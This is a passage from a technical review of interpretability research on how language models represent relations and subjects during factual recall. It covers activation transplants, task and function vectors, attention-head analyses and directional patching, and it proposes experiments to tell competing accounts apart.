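How the vector still produces the right language is less clear, because by then the last token has already extracted information about France. One possibility is that the vector only makes names of languages more likely relative to names of cities. The receiver's state already makes words associated with France more likely, and "French" fits both categories. This mechanism would be much cruder than a relation code that makes the model look up an attribute, and comparison with random directions cannot rule it out. A better check would use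 subjects whose language does not resemble the country's name, such as Brazil or Egypt, and report the rates for them separately.

The subject directions are also easy to overinterpret. Each comes from one pair of prompts, so in late layers it is roughly "Tokyo minus Paris", and adding it unsurprisingly produces "Tokyo". A high rate in late layers shows that the answer has reached the last token, but not that the model has a reusable code for Japan. Showing that would require a Japan vector that works across several relations.

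### Vectors from lists of examples

Researchers used in-context learning to extract reusable vectors before they applied the idea to ordinary factual prompts. With in-context learning, a model infers a task from examples in its prompt. Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", it continues with "Yellow", although the prompt never says that the task is to name colors.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, extracted the task as follows:

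1. Run the model on the examples followed by a dummy query, such as "Plum →".
2. Save the state at the last arrow after layer $L$. This is the task vector.
3. Run the model on "Corn →" with no examples, replace the arrow's state after layer $L$ with the task vector, and read the answer.

Hendel and colleagues tested task vectors on 18 tasks, including naming countries' capitals, using seven models from the LLaMA, GPT-J and Pythia families with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. The task vectors kept about 80 to 90% of the accuracy of the full example list, while the short prompt alone reached only 10 to 20%. The subject-only test of relation states lacks this short-prompt baseline. The query, plum, has the same role as Japan in a relation transplant, as a subject that should not leak into the result. The method performed poorly when Hendel and colleagues blocked attention to the query, although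 leaving it out would seem cleaner.

They also measured variation more directly. They made 50 vectors per task with LLaMA 7B, changing both the examples and the dummy query, and compared the distances between the vectors. Vectors for the same task were closer together than vectors for different tasks.

In a third experiment, they kept the examples for one task in the prompt and inserted the vector for another, so that the two tasks conflicted.

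| Task in the examples | Inserted task | Accuracy on the examples' task, no insertion | Accuracy on the inserted task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | To uppercase | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Last item of a list | First item of a list | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Present to past | Present to gerund | 0.96 | 0.95 |

The model usually performed the inserted task, even though the prompt still contained examples of the other task. None of the three pairs is about facts, but this is a stricter test of whether a vector can displace a definite competing request than relation rewriting with "the viscosity of Germany".

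Function vectors, which Todd and colleagues introduced in the same year, are meant to be added to a model's hidden state. Da Silva and colleagues describe the method as averaging each attention head's output over many example-list prompts for a task, then summing the averages for a selected set of heads. The sum leaves out most of what a full state contains. It can also be short compared with the state it is added to, so Da Silva and colleagues tried strengths up to 64.

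In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) uses a simpler difference-of-means method, subtracting the mean final-token state of prompts without examples from that of prompts with examples. In six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the resulting vectors transferred well between prompt wordings. For plurals, antonyms and past tenses in Llama-3.1-8B, moving a vector to a differently worded template reduced accuracy by less than 10 percentage points.

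This is good evidence that such a vector does not depend on a particular sentence frame. It does not test relation transfer, though, because every template already names the task, as in "The opposite of hot is". The vector only has to strengthen a task cue already in the receiving prompt. That may be why it worked best as early as layers 2 to 8, well below the layers where transferring whole states works. Nadaf also reports the best result over all layers and strengths, which makes the method look somewhat better than it is.

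Nadaf projected the vectors onto the vocabulary and found that even those with over 90% steering accuracy gave incoherent lists of tokens. If a vector worked merely by favouring a class of plausible answers, those answers should have been near the top of its list. At early layers, at least, the vector seems to affect what later layers compute. The late-layer relation directions could still work by directly favouring a class of words.

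### When one vector is not enough

The methods turned out to be less dependable than they appeared in the early papers, which tested few models. Da Silva and colleagues tried both kinds of vector on 11 tasks, including capitals, antonyms and translation, in up to 36 models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They counted how many combinations of model and task reached a given fraction of the accuracy the model achieves with five examples.

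| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, best settings found | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

Searching over layers, strengths and numbers of heads, instead of using the default settings, raised the share of combinations that reached 90% of the five-example accuracy from 20% to 52%. Even after the search, about a quarter did not reach half of that accuracy. The best layer varied widely between models and tasks, so if adding a relation vector at one layer and one strength has no effect, that is very weak evidence about whether the model has a movable relation code.

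Task vectors can also fail when a task mixes a mapping with its inverse, as in "a → A, B → b". *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested such mixtures. In Llama-7B, a task vector scored 0.91 for turning letters into uppercase and 0.99 for the reverse, but only 0.55 for the mixture, which the model solved perfectly from examples. With the vector, the model produced the right letter but not reliably in the right case. For singular and plural nouns, the vector scored 0.78 and 0.89 in the two directions and 0.51 on the mixture, compared with 0.76 on the mixture when the model was given examples.

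Their explanation is that a task vector acts like one example blended from all the examples in the list. In the simplified linear models they analyse, the model can learn only a rank-one matrix $W$ from one example, so all of its outputs lie along a single direction. The mixed task needs $Wx = y$ and $Wy = x$. Both outputs lie on the same line, so $y = kx$ for some number $k$. Then $Wy = kWx = k^2x$, which equals $x$ only if $k$ is 1 or −1. Among tasks of this kind, the vector can therefore handle only copying ($y = x$) and negation ($y = -x$).

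The measurements fit this pattern, since copying kept 0.98 and antonyms 0.73. But real models are not linear, and antonyms count as support only if a model represents "sad" as something like the negative of "happy". The practical consequence for relations is modest: a single vector for "swap country and capital" might fail, even though separate vectors for capital-of and its inverse could both work. Dong and colleagues also inserted a separate vector at every arrow in a prompt with a few examples, which raised Llama-13B's accuracy on the mixed tasks by only one to two points.

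Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, identify a different limit. When a prompt contains examples, the output $u$ of each attention head splits exactly into two parts:

$$u = w\,u' + b$$

Here $u'$ is what the head would output if it could not attend to the examples, $b$ is what it takes from them, and $w$ is the share of its attention that remains on the rest of the prompt. An added vector can replace $b$ but not $w$, because $w$ scales down whatever the head reads from the query and so has a different effect on each input. The researchers averaged $w$ and $b$ over sample prompts and reapplied them at every layer. This method beat fixed vectors overall on eight tasks in four Qwen3 and Llama 3 models, but on word-level and simple letter tasks, plain task vectors already recovered much of the benefit of examples. Looking up a capital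 is probably closer to those tasks than to the mathematics problems where fixed vectors fell short.

Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, tested whether two vectors can work together by adding pairs of vectors for output language, conciseness and jailbreaking (getting a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse) to four instruction-tuned models. Both effects appeared when each vector was added at its own best layer, which was earlier for language than for the other two. The vectors were also nearly at right angles to each other, so adding one barely changed the component along the other. Adding three vectors at once worked only partly.

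Two relation vectors would not combine in this way, because a single next word cannot be both the capital and the currency of France. A relation vector could combine with an output-language vector, however. In the English-to-Spanish transplants, the relation reached the last token before the output language did, at least in the two decoder-only models. Adding a capital-of vector at one layer and a Spanish vector at a later one should then make the model complete "The language of France is" with "París", but none of these papers tried it.

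## Finding which parts of the model carry the relation

Replacing a whole final-token state can show that the state contains a relation code. It can't show which components wrote the code, which directions in the state hold it or which later components read it. After layer 14, the state is the sum of the last token's embedding and everything that 14 layers have added at that position:

$$h_n^{14} = h_n^0 + \sum_{k=1}^{14}\Big(\sum_j a_n^{k,j} + m_n^k\Big)$$

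Here $a_n^{k,j}$ is the output of attention head $j$ in layer $k$, and $m_n^k$ is the output of that layer's MLP. Llama-3-8B has 32 heads per layer, so the sum has 448 head outputs and 14 MLP outputs. A transplant replaces all of them at once.

Researchers narrow down which parts carry the relation by using smaller patches, which replace one sublayer's output, the states at a few tokens, or the component along a single direction. When a smaller patch has no effect, that is weaker evidence that the replaced part doesn't carry the relation. If four heads each write part of the relation, replacing one head's output with its value from the donor prompt leaves three that still write "capital-of", and the answer may well stay "Paris".

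### Attention and MLP outputs at the last token

*Relation Also Knows* tests attention and MLP sublayers separately. The researchers added noise to the relation words of 1,000 prompts, restored the clean attention or MLP outputs at one token, and measured how much of the right answer's probability returned. Averaged over layers, the gain at the last token was 2.2 percentage points in GPT-2 XL and 3.2 in GPT-J. No other position gained more than 0.06 points. The last token also had the largest gain in Llama-2-7B, but that gain was only 0.06 points, which is too small to be strong evidence.

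The noisy and clean prompts share a subject, so the restored outputs may already contain the answer and not just the relation. Swapping in MLP outputs from a prompt about Japan's language would distinguish these two possibilities, but the paper's experiments only restore clean outputs after adding noise.

The paper's other evidence comes from which words the final-token state favours at each layer. For each relation, the researchers collected 200 possible answers from Wikidata, such as names of languages, and counted how many of the state's 50 top-scoring vocabulary tokens were on the list. In GPT-2 XL the share rose from the first layer to about layer 36 of 48 and then levelled off. For "Evan Dimas Darmono is a native speaker of", the top ten tokens at layer 35 included English, Arabic, Spanish, Sanskrit, Hindi and Italian, but not Indonesian, although Darmono is an Indonesian footballer.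 The state at that layer seems to favour languages in general rather than his language.

Switching off MLPs at the last token reduced the share of listed answers far more than switching off attention did. Attention still has to copy "native speaker" from the earlier positions, but turning it into a set of candidate languages apparently happens mostly in the MLPs.

*Relation Also Knows* goes further and concludes that the model extracts its answer from these candidates, but the evidence for this is weaker. The right answer was on the relation's list for 68% of facts in GPT-2 XL and 83% in GPT-J. Across the layers, the right answer's average rank improved as the share of listed answers rose (rank correlations of 0.97 and 0.73). But almost any two quantities that build up with depth will correlate strongly across layers, whether or not one causes the other.

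The additive account of recall fits better with a weaker interpretation, in which the relation only raises the scores of all languages and the subject's own contribution singles out "French". Late-layer steering with difference vectors could not rule out this crude mechanism either.

### The relation words

The relation has to be at the words that express it before it reaches the last token, so Wang and Xu looked for it there in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. They computed the same noise-and-restore effect as in the 2024 sweep, but for the state at every token and layer, with noise on the subject, the relation or both. When the relation was noisy, the states that restored the answer were almost all at the relation words, mostly in early to middle layers. When the subject was noisy, they were at the subject words. When both were noisy, only the last token's states in middle and late layers restored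 the answer.

Much of this pattern follows from the method. If the noise is on "capital", restoring the whole state at "capital" in an early layer removes the noise before it reaches most of the model, so the answer would return in any model that uses the word at all. When both the subject and the relation are noisy, restoring either one leaves the other noisy, so restoration can help only at a position where the model has already combined the two.

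The same point explains an apparent conflict with *Relation Also Knows*, where restoring activations at words before the subject, such as "The mother tongue language of", had almost no effect. That experiment restored only a sublayer's output, so the noise in the word's embedding stayed in the residual stream and kept affecting the layers above.

The claim that high relation scores lie almost entirely at the relation words looks too strong. Restoring the last token's state after the final layer must bring back the answer whichever words had noise added, so the last token's late layers should also have high scores for both the subject and the relation. The group's own 2024 experiments found such effects in both model families.

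The later swaps are more useful because they use prompts with different subjects and relations. Wang and Xu copied relation vectors from layers 0 to 10 at the relation words of one prompt to the relation words of another. They did the same with subject vectors from layers 0 to 14 and with the last token's states from layers 15 to 31. A swap succeeded if the model then gave the answer it would give if the words themselves had changed. The ranges below cover six relations.

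| States swapped | Template with the relation first | Template with the subject first |
|---|---|---|
| Relation words | 92.3–93.7% | 93.2–94.9% |
| Subject words | 92.4–97.1% | 95.3–97.3% |
| Relation and subject words | 89.2–92.5% | 88.5–92.7% |
| Last token | 99.1–100% | 99.3–100% |

Some of these cells are more informative than others. The last row had to be close to 100%, because the last token's final state determines the prediction. In "The capital of France is", the state at "capital" cannot depend on France, which comes later, so swapping it is much like editing the word. The relation swap is informative in "Given France, its capital is", where the state at "capital" could contain information about France. Relation vectors from prompts about other subjects still worked there at least 93% of the time. The subject swap is informative in the relation-first template, because the state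 at "France" could contain information about the relation. A state for "France" that the model computed after reading one relation still worked with a different relation at least 92% of the time.

Both results suggest that the relation and the subject stay separable even at words where the model could have mixed them. However, the vectors were averages, and it is unclear from the paper whether they were taken over tokens or over prompts. Averaging over prompts would remove most of the information about any one subject, which would make the swap an easier test than a transplant from a single donor.

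### Attention heads

Only attention can move the relation from the word "capital" to the last token, so some set of heads must do it. Each head's contribution at the last position $n$ is a weighted sum over the earlier tokens:

$$a_n^{k,j} = W_O^{k,j}\sum_{i \le n} \alpha_{n,i}^{k,j}\, v_i^{k,j}$$

where $v_i^{k,j}$ is what the head reads at token $i$, $\alpha_{n,i}^{k,j}$ is the share of its attention that goes there, and $W_O^{k,j}$ maps the result into the residual stream. Because this is a sum, researchers can split a head's output by the token it came from.

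Popovič and Färber used such contributions as inputs to the probes that picked the right relation out of five about 91% of the time. In the three Llama models, probes on the combined attention output scored 84 to 87%, so separating the output by head helped. Part of the gain may come from the selection step, which kept the 3,000 best features for each relation, because splitting the output by head gave it many more features to choose from.

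A more telling comparison used only what each head read from the subject's last token. Accuracy then fell to about 65%, still well above chance. Most of the relation information therefore came from other tokens, as the standard account of recall predicts. The above-chance accuracy isn't surprising, since the subject alone often narrows down the relation. For example, a sentence about a star is more likely to concern its constellation than its child.

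When the probe had to choose among 16 relations, results varied widely. For Llama-3.1-8B, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 99% for "constellation" and 40% for "part of". The probe was more precise for relations where most of its evidence came from a few heads than for those where it came from many. This does not by itself show that the model stores "constellation" in a few heads and spreads "part of" over many.

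That conclusion needs an intervention, because Popovič and Färber say their head scores explain the probe's decision, not the model's computation. The missing experiment would replace the outputs of the highest-scoring heads with their values from the prompt about Japan's language, check whether the model's answer changes from "Paris" to "French", and compare the result with doing the same for an equal number of randomly chosen heads. The vision-language study redirected 81% of answers by patching the queries of eight heads, which shows that a small set of heads can be enough, though it used a visual task and did not patch at the last token.

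### What later components do with a transplanted request

A transplant could succeed through a mechanism that the model never uses for ordinary prompts. Variengien and Winsor checked for this in Pythia-2.8b, using questions about a story. The donor prompt contained a question about the main character's name, and the receiver prompt contained one about the season. The researchers patched the donor's final-token state at layer 16 into the receiver. For comparison, they wrote reference prompts that put the donor's question after the receiver's story, so that the model answered the same question about the same story without a patch.

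The patched model gave the character's name an average probability of 0.69 and the season almost none. In the ordinary donor prompts, the right name had a probability of 0.85.

They then measured each component's direct effect, which is its influence on the output that doesn't pass through any later component. They replaced the component's contribution to the output with its value from a prompt with another question and recorded how far the right answer's logit fell relative to the alternatives. After the transplant, the heads that had attended to the season stopped doing so, and another set began to attend to the name. On average, attention to the name was 7% lower than in the reference prompts, and the heads' direct effect was 11% lower. The MLPs' direct effect was about 5% higher.

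By these averages, the upper layers process a transplanted request much as they process a real one, but individual components match less closely. Only 57% of the top contributors were the same in the patched and reference runs, compared with about 83% across repeated measurements of a single prompt.

Variengien and Winsor then tested whether attention alone could explain the result. They left the receiver's states in place but forced every head to distribute its attention over the story as it did in the reference prompt. If the request affected the answer only by directing the heads to the right word, this should have worked about as well as the full transplant. Instead, it gave the name a probability of only 0.14 and the season 0.06, with the remaining 0.80 on words that answer neither question.

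The heads contributed about as much as in the reference prompts, but the MLPs contributed 26% less. Variengien and Winsor speculate that late MLPs respond to the mismatch between the retrieved name and a state that still encodes a request for the season, and lower the name's score. A simpler possibility is that these MLPs raise the scores of names only when the state encodes a request for a name. Either way, a relation code appears to do more than steer attention, so describing it only as a query to the subject state is incomplete.

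The study also shows why lists of "relation heads" may not generalise. Variengien and Winsor listed the components responsible for more than 3% of the total effect on each prompt. On average, two prompts shared only 18% of these components. Prompts with the same question shared more, but still only 23% for the city and 33% for the character's name. Some heads retrieved the city only when it had one particular value, such as Cusco for one head and Valencia for another.

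If factual recall works in a similar way, heads selected using France and Japan could fail for Peru, even though a whole-state transplant works for all three. The similarity is uncertain because the story contains its answer, so the heads only have to copy it. For a remembered fact, late heads have to extract the answer from the subject state, and the MLPs may matter more.

### Directions within a state

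The finest patches ignore the model's components and move a single direction in its state. For a direction $v$ of length 1, the patch gives the receiver's state the donor's value along $v$ and changes nothing else:

$$h(x_r) \leftarrow h(x_r) + \big(v^\top h(x_d) - v^\top h(x_r)\big)\,v$$

Patching along a direction $v$ would be the ideal transplant if $v$ held the relation and nothing else. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for such a direction by training $v$ until the patched model gives the answer the researcher wants. However, training may find a direction that produces this answer but that the model does not normally use.

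Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) illustrate this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with a tiny network that returns its input unchanged. For input $x$, its hidden state is $(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x)$ and its output is $2h_2 + h_3$. Only $h_3$ carries the input to the output. The first number, $h_1$, varies with the input but has no effect on the output. Changing $h_2$ would change the output, but it is 0 for every input.

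Suppose the receiver's input is 1 and the donor's is 5. Patching the third number gives the correct output, 5. Patching along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ changes the hidden state from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, which also gives $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$, so the output doesn't distinguish the two patches. But the second patch uses the variation in the disconnected first number to activate the dormant second one.

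Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. In each prompt, two people such as Mary and John go somewhere together, and John then gives something to the other person. The model had to complete the sentence with "Mary", and the patches were meant to reverse its information about which name came first. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference in favour of the right name. A reduction of more than 100% means that the wrong name had the higher logit on average.

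| What the patch replaces at the last token | Reduction in logit difference | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation of the layer-8 MLP | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in that MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole state after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in that state | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Replacing everything in the MLP slightly helped the model give the right answer, but replacing one direction in it removed almost half of the logit difference. Most of that effect depended on the direction's disconnected part. Such parts can exist because the MLP compresses 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least three quarters of its dimensions can vary without changing its output. The researchers report the same problem for factual recall. They consider directions in the residual stream less vulnerable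 and present the one in the last row as a genuine success.

The word "illusion" is contentious. In the toy network, patching along the opposite combination, $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, changes the output by −4, which cancels the +4 from the illusory direction. One could therefore say the network has two active pathways that normally cancel out, instead of one disconnected number and one dormant one. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge the two descriptions are equivalent, and that the choice is arbitrary in their toy example. They think pairs of pathways that cancel out are implausible in real models, because almost every MLP between two communicating components would need such a pair.

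In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the definition would also rule out intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions, but they credit the examples with advancing the field.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, offer a test that doesn't depend on settling what counts as an illusion: compare the learned part with the whole state at the same place. For small changes, the effect of a patch is the product of the change in the state and the output's sensitivity to it. If $P$ projects onto the learned part, $\Delta$ is the difference between the donor's and receiver's states and $w$ is the sensitivity, then

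$$w^\top \Delta = w^\top P\Delta + w^\top (I - P)\Delta$$

The left side is the effect of the whole state, and the right side adds the effects of the learned part and the rest. The learned part can have a larger effect than the whole state only if the rest has an opposing effect. For the MLP in the table, the rest would have to contribute about −55%. The residual-stream direction also exceeds the effect of its whole state, though by only 17 points, and Makelov and colleagues regard it as faithful.

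Such excesses are common, and much of the cause is the training objective. On the CausalGym benchmark, DAS scored a median of two to three times as high as whole-state patching. The usual objective keeps rewarding a direction for making the wanted answer more likely, so training favours directions whose effects are too large. Tanyel and Ayvaz replaced this objective at the last state before the output with one that targets the effect of changing the whole input. This brought the learned effects close to the target across 14 models. Inside the network, the usual objective also produced effects at places where whole-state patching had no significant effect.

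A relation transplant complicates this comparison because the intended answer differs from the donor's. Late in the network, replacing the whole state produces "Japanese". A direction that transfers the relation but not Japan should be better at producing "French" than the whole state is, and the rest of the state should reduce this effect because it contains Japan. So if the direction has a larger effect than the whole state, that is not a sign here that the direction is false. A better target is the logit difference between "French" and "Paris" in an unpatched run of "The official language of France is", since that is the effect of actually asking the question.

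Patching the rest of the state would be a useful second check. If a direction holds all of the relation, everything outside it should carry the subject without the relation. At a layer where the donor's state holds "Japan" but not yet "Japanese", patching everything except that direction into the prompt about France's capital should produce "Tokyo". No whole-state patch at the last token is known to do this.

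## Explaining failed transplants

When a transplant from "The official language of Japan is" doesn't make the model answer "French", the wrong output narrows down the cause. But each kind of failure has several possible causes, and telling them apart usually takes another run.

### The model still answers "Paris"

The simplest explanation is that the patch was taken from too early a layer, before the relation reached the donor's last token. A sweep over later layers will show this, as long as it doesn't skip a narrow transfer window.

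If the patch doesn't produce "French" at any layer, the donor state may still have carried the relation, but later heads may have overridden it when they read "capital" again. Repeating the patch while blocking the last token's attention to "capital" in every layer above the patch would test this. If the answer changes to "French", the state did carry a usable relation code. If it stays "Paris", the result is less clear, because "capital" comes before "France" in this prompt, so the state at "France" may already favor the capital. Patching the same donor state into "Given France," avoids this problem because that prompt contains no relation. This test also needs an unpatched run, in case the model would have continued with "French" anyway.

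The patch may also have had an effect too small to change the top answer. In that case, the logit difference between "French" and "Paris" should rise more with a language donor than with an unrelated one.

Finally, the model may finish processing the request at an earlier token, as the vision-language model did. In that case, the next step is to patch the relation words and the subject as well.

### What a clean transfer and a copied answer leave open

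A transplant can work at layer 14 even if the model does not encode relations and subjects separately. If information about Japan has not reached the last token by that layer, the state there contains a relation and no subject, so it would transfer cleanly even if the two become completely entangled a few layers later. The transplant's success would then show only that the relation and the subject reach the last token at different layers.

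Agarwal tested where the subject is at this stage, using 83 pairs of prompts with the same relation but different subjects. For example, when the donor is "The capital of Japan is" and the receiver is "The capital of France is", the answer to look for is "Tokyo".

| State replaced | Donor's answer, early layers | Donor's answer, late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Subject token | 90–100% | 2–4% |
| Last token | about 2.4% | 88–97% |

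The high rate at the subject token in early layers is unsurprising, since replacing an early state at "France" is much like typing "Japan" instead. The later failure of this replacement is more informative, because it suggests that the necessary subject information must already have reached the last token. In all four models, the replacement stopped working within about two layers of the subject onset. The transfer window therefore seems to close when the subject information reaches the last token.

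After that point, a whole-state transplant produces "Japanese". Wang and colleagues take this as a sign of "entanglement" between relation and subject information, but the model would copy the answer in any of these cases:

- The state holds language-of and Japan as separate codes, which later layers combine.
- The state holds them in a form that nothing can split.
- The state holds only the finished answer, "Japanese".

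Separate codes may seem unlikely because attention heads normally extract the answer from the subject's position, which holds France in the patched run. The model would have to retrieve Japan's language at the last token without using a state at "Japan".

In *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (also circulated as *Multiple Streams of Relation Extraction*), Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) found that models can do something like this. They finetuned Llama 3, Gemma 1.1, Pythia-2.8b and GPT-2 XL on invented film credits, then ran the original models, swapping in the finetuned weights only at chosen token positions. Unlike patching, which replaces a state, this method keeps the state and changes the computation applied to it.

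With the finetuned weights only at the last token, Gemma ranked the right co-star among its top five tokens in 53% of cases. The original weights had processed the first actor's name, so the state at that name could not have contained the new fact. With the finetuned weights everywhere except at the first actor's name and the last token, accuracy was close to zero. In Gemma and Llama 3, most of the last-token recall came from the attention output matrices and the MLPs in the last quarter of the layers.

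A late final-token state could therefore contain Japan and the relation language-of without containing "Japanese", and the last MLPs could still produce the answer. Whether this happens for France and Japan is uncertain, because the film credits were new facts learned in finetuning and last-token recall was much weaker in Pythia and GPT-2 XL than in the other two models.

Countries that share a language can be used to tell the three cases apart. The donor is "The official language of Brazil is" and the receiver is "The capital of France is". At a layer late enough for copying, the patched model should answer "Portuguese". The test repeats the patch and adds a difference vector that replaces language-of with capital-of, averaged over countries other than Brazil and Portugal.

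| Output | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Brasília | The state still held Brazil, separately from the relation |
| Lisbon | The state held only "Portuguese", and the vector moved it to the capital most associated with that word |
| Portuguese | The vector was too weak, or the relation and subject cannot be split this way |
| Paris | Later heads took the subject from the receiver again |

Testing donor prompts about Mexico, Peru and Chile would add a useful check. If their late states hold only the word "Spanish", all three should lead to the same capital, probably Madrid. None of these papers includes such a test. Agarwal's relation vectors worked in late layers, but they were added to the receiver's own state, and its subject was still in the prompt, so this result can't show what a late donor state retains.

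### A joint code for facts stated in the prompt

Experiments with facts stated in the prompt provide some evidence that a model can hold a subject and a relation in the same state and keep them separable. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) gave Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B short texts about several entities, each with several attributes. In one text, a table is manufactured in Australia and designed in Italy, while a brush is designed in France and crafted in China. The researchers numbered entities and relations in order of appearance, so the table is entity 1 and the brush is entity 2, while "manufactured in" is relation 1 and "designed in" is relation 2. China belongs to entity 2 and relation 1, because "crafted in" expresses the same relation as "manufactured in".

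The researchers fitted a regression that predicts both numbers from the middle-layer state at an attribute word such as "China". A few directions gave a nearly perfect fit. Along the top two directions, the states formed a rough grid, with entities separated in one direction and relations in the other. The grid alone is modest evidence, because the regression is designed to find directions that predict these numbers.

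The interventions are more convincing. Dai and colleagues illustrate one in a shorter version of the paper from March 2026, which was not peer reviewed. The query tells the model that table goes with Australia and asks what goes with brush. The answer is China, where the brush was made, because Australia is where the table was made. Shifting the relation number in the state at "Australia" from 1 to 2 changes the answer to France, where the brush was designed. Across five kinds of text, such shifts lowered the original answer's logit and raised the expected new answer's.

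Dai and colleagues propose that the last token combines the two numbers into one point on the grid, and that the model then searches the text for the attribute at that point. They tested this by also shifting the numbers at the last token. If they are right, the last token's state holds both the relation and the subject, and either can change without the other. Transplanting the whole state would move both, so copying in such a model would not be evidence of entanglement.

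However, this code may have little to do with remembered facts. "Relation 2" mostly records a position in a text's order, and "The capital of France is" has no such order. Attributes with similar relations did end up close together, so the code isn't purely positional. But a regression fitted to one kind of text predicted the numbers in another only moderately well, with $R^2$ typically between 0.45 and 0.8. The texts were also synthetic, and Dai and colleagues note that models may use other mechanisms to connect entities with their attributes.

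### What the additive account predicts

*Summing Up the Facts* offers a different explanation of recall, in which the relation may never tell the model which attribute to look up. The paper mainly studies Pythia-2.8b, with prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". It measures how much each component directly raises the logit of each possible answer, and divides a head's contribution according to the token it reads from. It identifies four kinds of component:

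- **Subject heads** read from the subject and promote its attributes whatever the relation. For Michael Jordan, one of them promotes "basketball" even when the prompt asks for his country.
- **Relation heads** read from the relation words and promote many answers of the right type, such as cities when the prompt asks for a capital. They do not favor the right city.
- **Mixed heads** read from both and do both jobs.
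- **MLPs** at the last token also promote answers of the right type.

The model answers "Italy" because Italy is both an attribute of the Colosseum and a country, so both sources raise its score and no single component has to determine the answer.

A simplified version of the paper's account predicts the results of relation transplants, which the paper does not test. Suppose the relation adds $\rho$ to the logit of every answer of the right type, and the subject adds $\sigma$ to the logit of each of its attributes. After a patch, a share $a$ of the relation contribution and a share $b$ of the subject contribution come from the donor, and the rest comes from the receiver. Both shares grow as the patch moves to later layers, because the donor state then includes the output of more heads.

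| Answer | Logit after the patch |
|---|---|
| Paris | $(1-a)\rho + (1-b)\sigma$ |
| French | $a\rho + (1-b)\sigma$ |
| Japanese | $a\rho + b\sigma$ |
| Tokyo | $(1-a)\rho + b\sigma$ |
| German | $a\rho$ |

"French" beats "Paris" when $a > \tfrac{1}{2}$, and it beats "Japanese" when $b < \tfrac{1}{2}$. The transfer window is therefore the range of layers where the donor state supplies most of the relation contribution but not yet most of the subject contribution. "Tokyo" could win only if the donor state supplied most of the subject contribution first, which may be why no layer is known to produce it. The switch from "French" to "Japanese" can be abrupt even when $b$ rises gradually, because the top answer changes as soon as $b$ passes $\tfrac{1}{2}$.

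The few heads that the paper names are in layers that fit this order. A relation head used for both sports and countries is in layer 13, and two of the subject heads are in layers 17 and 22. However, three heads are too few to establish a pattern.

This derivation also matters for interpreting successful transplants, because the standard and additive accounts both predict "French". In the standard account, the donor state is a query that makes heads extract France's language instead of its capital. In the additive account, the subject heads extract both regardless of the donor state, which only promotes languages.

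Two relations with the same type of answer can be used to test whether the donor state carries only that type or something more specific. For example, the donor prompt could be "Albert Einstein was born in the city of" and the receiver prompt "Mozart died in the city of". The receiver's own answer is Vienna, and transferring the relation would give Salzburg. Both are cities associated with Mozart, so a donor state that only promotes cities can't change one answer into the other. If the model answers "Salzburg", the state carried something more specific than the type of answer.

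A more direct test is to measure what the subject heads write after the patch. If they promote "Paris" as strongly as before, that supports the additive account. If they stop, the donor state has changed what they extract. In the story questions that Variengien and Winsor studied, heads that had attended to the season stopped doing so after the transplant, so pure addition cannot explain that task. *Summing Up the Facts* also allows for such effects, reporting that the relation affects where some subject heads attend.

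The paper is also limited by its small, handwritten dataset and by counting a fact as known if the right answer is among the top ten tokens. Its prompts put the subject first, so information about the subject can reach the relation words. In such a donor prompt, even a head that attends only to the relation words could carry some information about Japan to the last token.

### The right type of answer for the wrong subject

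The additive account could also explain answers such as "German" or "English", which are not the language of either country. Around the layer where copying takes over, "French" and "Japanese" each get only half of the subject contribution. Their lead over other languages is smallest there, so a language that is generally likely in the model's output could get a higher score than both. If this is the cause, such errors should be most common near that layer, and the same few languages should appear for many different receivers.

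If the errors occur throughout the transfer window and vary with the receiver, the problem is more likely to be in the lookup. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, by Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), shows that lookups differ between relations. They tried to replace the computation from subject to answer with a single linear map (plus a constant) for each relation:

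$$o \approx \beta W_r s + b_r$$

Here $s$ is the state at the subject in a middle layer, and $o$ is the last token's final state, from which the model predicts the answer. They calculated $W_r$ and $b_r$ from the model's derivatives on eight examples. $\beta$ corrects the scale. They tested 47 relations on GPT-J, and the map gave the same answer as the model for most subjects in 48% of those relations.

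For company CEOs, no linear method tested matched the model more than 6% of the time, although GPT-J could name the CEOs of 69 companies. The method did worst on relations whose answers are names of people or companies. One possible explanation in the paper is that there are too many such names to encode linearly at a single layer, so the model may look them up over several layers.

If so, a relation code that arrives late might miss the start of the lookup, and CEO transplants should fail more often than capital transplants. The evidence is mixed. CEOs were an exception when Wang and colleagues inserted relation states into subject-only prompts, but not when they inserted them into full questions. These tests also used different models, so the comparison is loose. Still, the success with full questions suggests that a relation can transfer even if no linear map captures it. A transplant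 changes only the input at one point and leaves the model's nonlinear computation in place, so it can work even if the lookup isn't simple.

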